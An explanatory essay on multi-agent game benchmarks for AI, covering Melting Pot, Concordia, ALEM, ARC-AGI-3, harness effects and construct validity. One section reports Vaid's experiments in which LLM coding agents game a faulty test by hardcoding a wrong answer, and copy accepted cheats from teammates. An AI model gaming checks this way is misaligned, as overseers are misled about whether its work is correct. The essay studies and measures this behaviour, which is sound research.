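In one substrate, Clean Up, players earn rewards by eating berries. The berries stop growing if a nearby river gets too dirty, but cleaning it earns nothing, so each player would rather leave the job to someone else. The background players include one that cleans only when others do. In Commons Harvest, apples regrow only if the players leave some in each patch, so a greedy player can permanently destroy a patch.

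In the first experiments, some agents were trained to maximise everyone's average reward. In several substrates they did well with each other but poorly in the test, because they had learned only to cooperate and selfish strangers could easily exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only agents trained this way learned to do much better than random play. Leibo and colleagues conclude that a good agent has to balance its own interests against the group's according to the situation.

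In a game about chemical reactions, one type of agent did well in training but badly in the universalization tests, where it played with copies of itself, because some agents had become specialists that relied on others to do the rest of the work.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, most with mixed motives. It also recommends measuring what happens to the background players. If a visitor raises its own reward by 10 while seven neighbours each lose 2, its score goes up even though the group's total reward falls by 4. A win rate in a two-team game can't reveal this harm, because each team is supposed to make the other lose.

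Even a test of cooperation can reward something else. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed a Melting Pot contest with 23 teams and 51 new scenarios. It estimated each entry's abilities from its scores and from labels describing what each scenario required. The leading entries tended to do especially well where cooperation wasn't needed, and some lower-scoring entries appeared to be more cooperative. The winner used hand-written rules for particular substrates. The estimates depend on the labels, but they are a good reason to report scores by scenario instead of relying on the average.

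Melting Pot lacks much of what makes a shooter difficult. Its agents see a flat world from above, in images 88 pixels square, slightly larger than FTW's. A player doesn't have to judge distance or look up and down, and the game doesn't advance until it acts. Melting Pot includes a flat version of capture the flag, in which teams paint the ground to gain an advantage. The original collection also left out communication in language.

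### Concordia adds persuasion

In the 2024 Concordia contest, agents dealt with one another entirely in words. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five settings, in which merchants haggle over prices, workers decide whether to strike, friends choose a pub, villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show play a series of small games. An agent says what it wants to do, and a "game master" in the software determines what happens.

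In the strike, every worker gains if enough of them stop working to force the boss to raise wages, but each would rather keep earning while the others strike. An agent therefore has to judge who will keep a promise and persuade the undecided, which capture the flag doesn't require.

All 25 teams used the same small language model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, and competed by writing the software around it. The average score in new scenarios was 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible result to the best. Only five agents clearly beat the baseline, a simple "rational" agent. Scores were lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour, and the best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion.

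The model was small even in 2024, so these scores are poor evidence about the agents of late 2026. Smith and colleagues also report that several participants' agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, which suggests that the participants had tuned them too closely to those scenarios. The method is more useful than the scores, but it does not test seeing, moving or acting in real time.

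### ALEM adds long tasks that need several agents

ALEM, which Tessera and colleagues released in June 2026, keeps a world that agents can move around in, and its games are much longer. Three agents explore, trade, build and fight through nine generated levels for up to 10,000 steps. Each new game also changes which jobs need joint action or a handover, and how many agents must take part, so agents can't rely on a fixed routine.

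Each agent has a speciality, but any agent can attempt any job. A specialist always succeeds, while others succeed with probability 1 − α, where α sets the difficulty. At the hardest setting α is 0.9, so a non-specialist succeeds one time in ten.

The thirteen language models tested earned about 6% of the available reward on average. This figure hardly changed with difficulty, which suggests that most models coordinated too little for stricter requirements to matter. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception. Without any training in the game, it scored 17.5% on coordination at the hardest setting, almost matching the 17.6% of agents trained for a billion steps. Without messages, its coordination score fell to 5.3%, while its score on ordinary tasks fell by only about two percentage points.

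Three of the researchers also played as a team. At the hardest setting, they earned 22.1% of the total reward after only 455 steps, compared with 15.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's teams. This was one session by people who knew the game very well, but it shows that better play is possible. The tests don't include newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

ALEM can provide images, but the language models played from text, and the game did not advance until they acted. The text also included hints about what required cooperation. The model Gemma-4 31B scored 8.8% on coordination with these hints and the coordination rules, but only 0.7% when it received just the rules of the ordinary survival game. ALEM also supplies the goals. Its designers call it open-ended because its list of achievements is long and varied, but the list is finite and every achievement has a set reward.

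### A win rate does not record cheating

A win counts the same whether an agent played as intended, exploited a quirk of the physics (as agents did in hide-and-seek), or read the game's source code. Someone has to check how the agent won to tell whether it broke the rules.

An undetected cheat can affect more than one result if other agents copy it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments, with the design and main analysis fixed in advance, involving 20,111 agents using six commercial models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail that test. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a particular test, so an honest agent could either accept the failure or report the fault. A cheating agent might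 write code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, and code that passed the visible tests was marked "accepted". Of the agents that saw a cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison could exaggerate the effect, because some problems may tempt every member of a team to cheat. Vaid's experiments with planted cheats are better evidence of cause. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1. GPT-5.6 Luna's starting rate was high probably because a sentence in the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, this sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat.

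Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Telling agents that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents may see acceptance as permission, that the cheat may show them a method that works, or both.

Warnings helped most when they came early. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated. That fell to 12 after one honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, and to 2 after two did. But once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

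The effect could carry over to a new problem. When agents started a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared.

Vaid also connected 256 agents in networks where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so whether a cheat spreads depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

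These results come from one kind of programming task and mostly from a single model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. They show that cheating can spread between agents, but not how often it would spread in a game. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread through a large group of agents, although the agents involved were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

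### What a game would have to log

Researchers could test for the same effect in capture the flag with a cheat they already know about. Suppose there is a gap in one wall, the rules forbid using it, and the researchers control one of the players. In half the matches, chosen at random, this player goes through the gap to fetch a flag, and in the other half it plays honestly. The effect on its teammate is

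P(teammate uses the gap | it saw the cheat) − P(teammate uses the gap | it saw honest play)

To calculate this and explain the result, the testbed would have to log:

- the rules each agent received and the model or policy it used;
- every player's position and actions, including attempts to cheat that did not lead to a flag;
- what each agent had seen of the cheat, whether on its screen, in a message or in shared notes;
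- whether the game counted the flag, disallowed it or later reversed the decision;
- how often the same kind of agent uses the gap when it plays alone, and whether it cheats again on a new map.

Software can search these logs for known cheats, but it will miss new ones. Vaid had language models read every submission that the detection software flagged and a random tenth of the others, without telling the models which experimental condition each came from. The first version of the software was right about only 78% of the submissions it flagged. A game would need the same kind of check, with reviewers watching the flagged matches and some that look normal.

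Agents can also acquire a cheat during training without seeing another agent use it. In population-based training, a trick that wins matches could spread when one agent copies another's parameters. To trace this, researchers would need a record of which agent copied which, and when.

### Which omissions could designers repair?

Many of these omissions are useful. Players who return after being tagged keep producing data, and short matches give researchers many results. A contest between two teams has a clear winner, while in a game with mixed motives, researchers must decide whose gains count and how much. Failures are also easier to explain in a simpler game. For example, if two agents can't keep a truce in Melting Pot's two-dimensional world, researchers can rule out poor aim as the cause.

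Games are also easy to change. Researchers can build new arenas with ROAR's map editor, and the game already keeps defeated players out for the rest of the match. The table lists changes that could add the missing features.

| Missing feature | Possible change | What would remain difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting losses | Keep defeated players out for a whole series of matches | Agents get less practice, and only their score is at stake |
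| Reputation | Give players permanent names and let them remember earlier matches | Each series takes much longer |
| Large groups of strangers | Add players trained by many different research groups | Running many agents costs more |
| Bargaining | Let teams talk and score each one separately | A win rate no longer measures success |
| Evidence of cheating | State the rules and keep full logs | Reviewers still have to find unexpected cheats |
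| Choosing a goal | Give a vague instruction and let people judge the result | The judges may disagree |

Designers could add lasting losses, reputation and larger groups with little more than new software and more computing time. To add bargaining, they would have to change the scoring as well as the map. If they added a shared supply of shields but still rewarded only winning, a team would use up the whole supply whenever that hurt its opponents more than itself. Designers could make these changes one at a time, since it would be very hard to tell why a team failed in a game with all of them.

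The hardest thing to add to these games is a test of how well agents choose their own goals. People could judge a Minecraft settlement by its safety, its food supply or how interesting it is to explore, and the choice of criteria could change which agents ranked first. If the researchers announced their criteria in advance, the agents would be pursuing a goal that someone else had chosen. If they kept the criteria secret, an agent could do badly just because it guessed wrong about what the judges would like.

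## Is success in a game evidence of general capability?

When Jaderberg and colleagues first described FTW in 2018, they wrote that its results brought researchers closer to the goal of human-level intelligence. A win rate at capture the flag supports that claim only if the score reflects skill at the game, the skill reflects a broader ability such as planning or teamwork, and that ability is a sign of general capability, meaning competence at a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones.

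| Step in the argument | What it assumes | A result that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| From a high score to skill at the game | The score didn't come from leaked answers, weak opponents or a convenient interface | The score collapses when researchers reword the text or change the opponents |
| From skill at the game to a broader ability | No agent can win without the ability, and the winner can also use it elsewhere | Agents without the ability win just as often, or the winner fails at another task that needs it |
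| From a broader ability to general capability | The abilities tested are a fair sample of the ones that matter | The agent can't learn unfamiliar tasks that most people pick up quickly |

Success in a game doesn't always show a broader ability. The StarCraft agents that won by following a timetable didn't have to work out anything about hidden enemies. The hide-and-seek agents had built forts for millions of games but had no advantage at building a shelter.

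In *lmgame-Bench* (2025), which tests language models on six well-known games, some scores probably came partly from memorized text rather than skill. One of the games, Ace Attorney, is a courtroom drama whose dialogue fans have posted online. Models whose output resembled those transcripts tended to score higher. This correlation disappeared after the researchers masked the names, paraphrased the text and required the models to reason.

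### Does the test measure what it claims to measure?

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Researchers can't measure teamwork directly, the way they can time a lap with a stopwatch, so they have to choose a task that stands in for it and argue that it is a good substitute.

AI researchers often leave that argument out. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the articles that introduced these benchmarks, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. When two reviewers read the same article, they agreed only moderately,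 so the exact percentages are uncertain. The review didn't cover agents like FTW, but many of its recommendations apply to games. These include measuring the parts of a complex ability separately and testing for unrelated skills that could affect the score.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two standard checks from the social sciences. *Convergent validity* means that different tests of the same ability give similar results. *Discriminant validity* means that tests of different abilities can be told apart. The simplest model behind both checks treats a score as

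x = λθ + ε

where θ is the hidden ability, λ is how strongly the test depends on it, and ε is everything else that affects the score. If θ and x are on a standard scale and the errors are unrelated, two tests with λ = 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

Suppose two shooters are meant to measure teamwork, and agents' scores on them correlate at 0.64. If scores on each game also correlate at 0.8 with scores on a pure test of aim, aim alone could explain the whole correlation between the games (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64). The correlation would then be weak evidence of convergent validity, because the games might not both measure teamwork. Researchers therefore also need to test agents on other abilities that could affect their scores.

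### Chollet: skill can be bought

François Chollet gave one of the best-known arguments against using skill as evidence of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). When a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess and everyone has limited time to practise. We can't infer the same about a program, because its developers can build in knowledge of the game or supply practically unlimited training data. They can make the program as skilled as they want this way without making it any better at learning something else.

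Chollet therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His formula, in very simplified form, is

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

*Priors* are what the system knows before it starts, *experience* is what it receives while learning, and *generalisation difficulty* is how far the task goes beyond both. Suppose two agents, each with priors of 10, reach the same score on a new game with a difficulty of 60. An agent that needs 20 units of experience gets 60 / (10 + 20) = 2, while an agent that needs 290 gets 60 / (10 + 290) = 0.2. The full definition uses a measure of information that no program can compute exactly, so researchers must use substitutes, such as the number of actions an agent takes to solve an unfamiliar puzzle.

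FTW does badly by this standard because it had practised capture the flag far more than the people it beat. Its wins are good evidence that it plays that game well, but weak evidence that it could learn another game quickly.

However, learning efficiently is different from being able to do many things. A system that needed an enormous amount of training could still be useful at almost any task if its training covered enough tasks. Chollet's argument is strongest for tasks the training didn't cover, because they require an agent to learn something new.

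### Raji and colleagues: no test contains everything

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object to the very idea of a general benchmark. The title refers to a children's book in which the Sesame Street character Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. Its rooms hold odd, arbitrary collections, and a final door marked "everything else" leads outside.

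Raji and colleagues think influential benchmarks resemble this museum. Their main examples are ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. Researchers treated scores on them as progress towards general vision or general language understanding. But the people who chose the tasks often did so because the data were available, and they had no systematic account of why those tasks should represent the whole ability. Adding more tasks doesn't solve this problem, and it encourages researchers to compete for a score whose connection to real uses is unclear. Raji and colleagues recommend using benchmarks for specific, clearly stated purposes, along with other methods such as audits and detailed error analysis.

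This is a convincing objection to calling any one score a measure of general ability, but it doesn't prove that a varied set of tests is uninformative. Although researchers can't test an agent on everything, they can check whether its results on some tasks predict its results on others chosen separately.

### The case for many unfamiliar games

In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) accept that a single game tests too little and propose using, in principle, every game that people could invent and enjoy. They argue that people create games partly to practise for life. Some games require planning, while others require judging people's intentions or navigating a complicated space. An agent that could learn any of them as fast as a person would therefore need most of human intelligence.

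Researchers sampled 7,500 games from Apple's App Store and the PC game shop Steam, and kept an initial 100 that were popular, quick to play and possible to rebuild. A language model wrote a simple version of each, and people played it and suggested corrections. A new game took about half an hour to make, so researchers can keep adding games that no model has trained on.

The 106 human participants each played ten games, for two minutes per game. Seven models also played, and the game paused every second so they could choose their next actions. The best model scored 8.5% of the human median. All seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from 2025, so the result doesn't show how well the best models of December 2026 would do.

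The averaging method makes the figure lower than the models' score on a typical game. Ying and colleagues used a geometric mean, which penalises failures heavily, and counted any score below 1% as 1%. A model that scores 25% of the human level on two-thirds of the games and 1% on the rest has an ordinary average of 17% but a geometric mean of about 8.5%. The models' results roughly fit this pattern, with almost no progress on 30–40% of the games. Giving those failures a lot of weight is reasonable when the claim is about generality.

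Raji and colleagues' objection still applies to the choice of games. Ying and colleagues excluded games that take long to play or need a lot of specialist knowledge, and acknowledge that the rest cover only casual digital games. Even a test that included every human game would leave out work that nobody would do for fun, such as checking a hundred pages of accounts. If games prepare people for life, they plausibly sample important abilities, but we can't tell from that argument how well they sample them.

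### Do game scores agree with other tests?

*lmgame-Bench* compared eight models' game results with their scores on 20 other benchmarks. Results in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, correlated with mathematics and coding scores, while results in Ace Attorney correlated with language scores. These plausible correlations are some evidence of convergent validity, and the differences between games suggest that they don't all measure the same thing.

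Eight models is a very small sample for comparing game rankings with benchmark rankings. At that size, a rank correlation must reach about 0.74 to have less than a one-in-twenty probability of arising by chance. The comparison covered five games and 20 benchmarks, or 100 pairs, so about five pairs would pass that threshold even if no game were related to any benchmark. The researchers also predicted each game's ranking from five groups of benchmarks. The predictions fitted well for four games, with correlations from 0.83 to 0.93, but each formula had six adjustable numbers, including a constant, and was fitted to only eight models. Even with that flexibility, the predictions fitted poorly for Super Mario Bros. and the number puzzle 2048, with correlations below 0.3.

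In a preliminary analysis, Ying and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.94 between their models' game scores and a general index of capability. However, the differences among the top six of their seven models were not statistically significant, so another round of games could have ranked those six differently.

*GENSTRAT* (2026) gives better evidence because it checks predictions on new games. It ranks eleven models by their play in strategy games. This ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the ranking on LMArena, which is based on whose answers people prefer. After the researchers controlled for LMArena rank, the correlation between the game ranking and results on new games was still 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.00). GPT-6 Astra did better in both the old and the new games than its LMArena rank suggested, and Claude Fable 5.1 did worse in both.

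These models therefore seem to have an ability at strategy games that carries over to new ones and that LMArena only partly captures. This supports the idea that skill at one game reflects a broader ability. It also counts against treating a game ranking as a ranking of general capability, since such a ranking would have agreed more closely with LMArena's. Some of the disagreement may come from LMArena, though, because it relies on people's preferences, which are also an imperfect measure of general capability.

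### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 puts Chollet's argument into practice. It is the third version of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, a series that Chollet created and the ARC Prize Foundation maintains. The foundation released it in March 2026. It consists of small two-dimensional puzzle games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting.

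The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. According to *VISTA* (2026), which presents software for playing these games, an agent gets full credit for completing a level in as many actions as the human baseline, up to 115% for using fewer, partial credit for using more, and none for an unfinished level. Later levels count for more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public took part, and that each level's baseline is the median number of actions among those who completed it. An earlier version of the scoring used the second-best person, but according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, one unlucky early choice could put such a strict target out of reach.

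ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports early scores close to zero, with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. These scores did not show that such models were unable to discover rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five of the games in short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five without knowing the rules. Much of the difficulty probably came from reading the grids, although the text versions could not copy the spatial puzzles exactly and may have been easier in other ways.

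The software around the model, called a *harness*, also affected the score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, although it had already solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and kept only the notes the model chose to write. OpenAI tripled the score by retaining the reasoning and summarising older parts of the conversation. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison needs one set-up without provider-specific features.

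ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. The best scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results* and its report on GPT-6 Astra. The standard-harness scores come from that report and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
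| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness changes which model comes first and makes some popular comparisons misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's launch coverage compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. With its reasoning retained between actions, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even at the setting for no extra reasoning, well above its best result in the standard harness.

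The higher scores are better evidence of what the models can do. A person who forgot their train of thought after every move and had to rely on written notes would also play worse, but we wouldn't conclude that they were bad at learning games. The standard harness is useful for testing note-taking and for comparing providers' models under the same conditions, but its scores underestimate how well the models learn when they can use their ordinary memory.

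By ARC Prize's measure, people no longer have an advantage over AI at learning in these games. With its reasoning retained, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to still need more actions than people even after it could complete the games. This result answers much of Chollet's objection, because GPT-6 Astra needed little experience in each new game.

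Counting actions only partly answers the question, because the count leaves out what a player knew beforehand. A language model has trained on far more text than anyone could read, and its developer may also have trained it on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, warns that earlier versions became open to overfitting once developers had training data aimed at them. GPT-6 Astra was scored on games that ARC Prize has not released to the public, so it could not simply have memorised published solutions, but it may have practised on games of the same type. People also bring years of experience to a new puzzle, and nobody knows how to measure the two kinds of preparation on the same scale.

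Human knowledge can also go into the harness instead of the model. For an entry on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, ARC Prize built as much human intelligence as possible into the software, and the entry scored 95.3% on the public games in April. A general-purpose harness with memory and code tools scored 5.2% in May. This is very close to Chollet's original point that developers can raise a system's score by supplying knowledge themselves. The best entries from outside teams, which reached 99–100% by July, had to be general-purpose, and many worked by writing and testing a small program that simulated the game.

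*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56 with an open model, a single graphics card and no internet access. The entry saved confirmed and rejected rules to files and used them later in the game. Frieder credits many design and training choices rather than any one component, so the score can't be attributed to the model alone.

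ARC Prize doesn't regard the near-perfect scores as proof of artificial general intelligence. Its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and it is developing a fourth version about inventing new ideas, with a launch planned for early 2027, according to Faisal. The games also wait for the player to act and have no teammates or opponents who learn. In capture the flag, time pressure alone can reverse a ranking. High scores on ARC Prize's games are therefore good evidence that the best models can work out unfamiliar rules, but they show almost nothing about how those models would play capture the flag.

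### Did general models come from game training?

Today's most capable models mostly didn't grow out of game-playing agents like FTW, which is some evidence against the idea that success in games leads to general capability. Developers first train these models to predict huge amounts of text, along with images and other data, and then train them further on human preferences and on problems whose answers software can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. Developers don't publish complete lists of their training data, so games may have contributed, but nothing suggests that they were the main source.

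Some methods from game research did carry over to language models. OpenAI trained its Dota 2 agent with proximal policy optimisation, and later used the same algorithm to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow instructions. Christiano and colleagues tested training from human preferences on Atari games and simulated robots in 2017, before it became a standard way to train language models. Games helped researchers develop these learning methods, but the later work did not reuse the game-playing policies.

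Game training can still improve a general model in limited ways. The researchers behind *lmgame-Bench* trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, by reinforcement learning on a simplified version of Sokoban:

| Test | Before training | After training on Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris, simplified | 9.0 | 17.6 |
| Blocksworld planning, in text | 64.7 | 64.1 |
| Blocksworld planning, in 2D | 9.0 | 29.5 |
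| WebShop, online shopping tasks | 7.0 | 19.1 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 89.5 | 89.0 |
| BIRD, database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 |

The researchers conclude that skills in planning and spatial reasoning carried over, but the results for Blocksworld suggest a narrower explanation. In Blocksworld, the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks. It improved a great deal when the blocks were shown in a 2D layout but not when the problem was in ordinary text, so it may have become better at reading grids rather than at planning. That wouldn't explain the gain in WebShop, which might come from practice at acting over several turns. The model did not improve at mathematics, and it got worse at database queries.

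### Inferring separate abilities

Researchers can learn more from a game if they don't reduce an agent's performance to a single score. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) presents *measurement layouts*, statistical models that relate what each task demands to what an agent can do. One of its examples is Animal-AI, a 3D environment in which an agent searches an arena for food, in tasks inspired by animal experiments. The tasks differ in known ways, such as how far away the food is.

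This allows researchers to express navigation ability in metres. An agent with an ability of 20 metres nearly always reaches food much closer than that, succeeds about half the time at 20 metres and nearly always fails far beyond it. A simple curve with this shape is

P(reaches the food) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(N − d)/5))

where N is the agent's navigation ability, d is the distance, and the 5, chosen here for illustration, sets how gradually success declines. Visual ability, V, can follow the same curve, with smaller food making a greater demand. If the agent has to see the food and also reach it, its chance of success is the product of the two probabilities.

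Two invented agents differ in navigation (N) and vision (V). Agent A navigates well but sees poorly, with N = 40 and V = 20, while Agent B has N = 20 and V = 40. Near food is 10 metres away and far food is 30 metres away. Large food has a visual demand of 10 and small food has a visual demand of 30.

| Task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Near, large food | 88% | 88% |
| Near, small food | 12% | 78% |
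| Far, large food | 78% | 12% |
| Far, small food | 10% | 10% |
| Average | 47% | 47% |

The average gives no reason to choose between agent A and agent B, but if the next job is to fetch large objects from 30 metres away, A should succeed 78% of the time and B only 12%.

In practice, researchers see the successes and failures and have to work back to the abilities:

P(N, V | results) ∝ P(results | N, V) · P(N, V)

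The model starts with a wide range of possible values for each ability and gives more weight to those that would have made the observed results likely. If agent A fails to get small food at 30 metres, the cause could be poor eyesight or poor navigation. Its successes with large food at the same distance make poor navigation unlikely, and its failures with small food nearby point to poor eyesight. The model can also include biases, such as a habit of turning the same way, that would otherwise look like a lack of ability.

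In the Animal-AI results, this method separated navigation from visual ability most clearly for agents in the middle of the ranking. This is to be expected, because when an agent passes or fails almost every test, its results show little about which demands are hard for it.

Ying and colleagues used a similar but rougher method, in which people rated each game for seven demands, including memory and planning. The models did worst on games that demanded memory, planning or learning how an unfamiliar world works. But a game that requires a lot of memory may also require a lot of planning, so comparing groups of games can't show which caused the failure. A measurement layout can separate the effects of memory and planning only if some games require one without the other.

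Capture the flag would suit this method well because researchers can generate maps to order. They could vary the distance between the bases, the size of the flag on the screen, how long a player has to remember the flag's position, and whether one player can make a capture alone. If an agent's results decline only when a capture needs two players, the agent probably has a problem with teamwork. That conclusion depends on listing the right demands. If captures that need two players also leave less time for each decision, and the model has no term for speed, researchers will wrongly attribute a slow agent's failures to poor teamwork.
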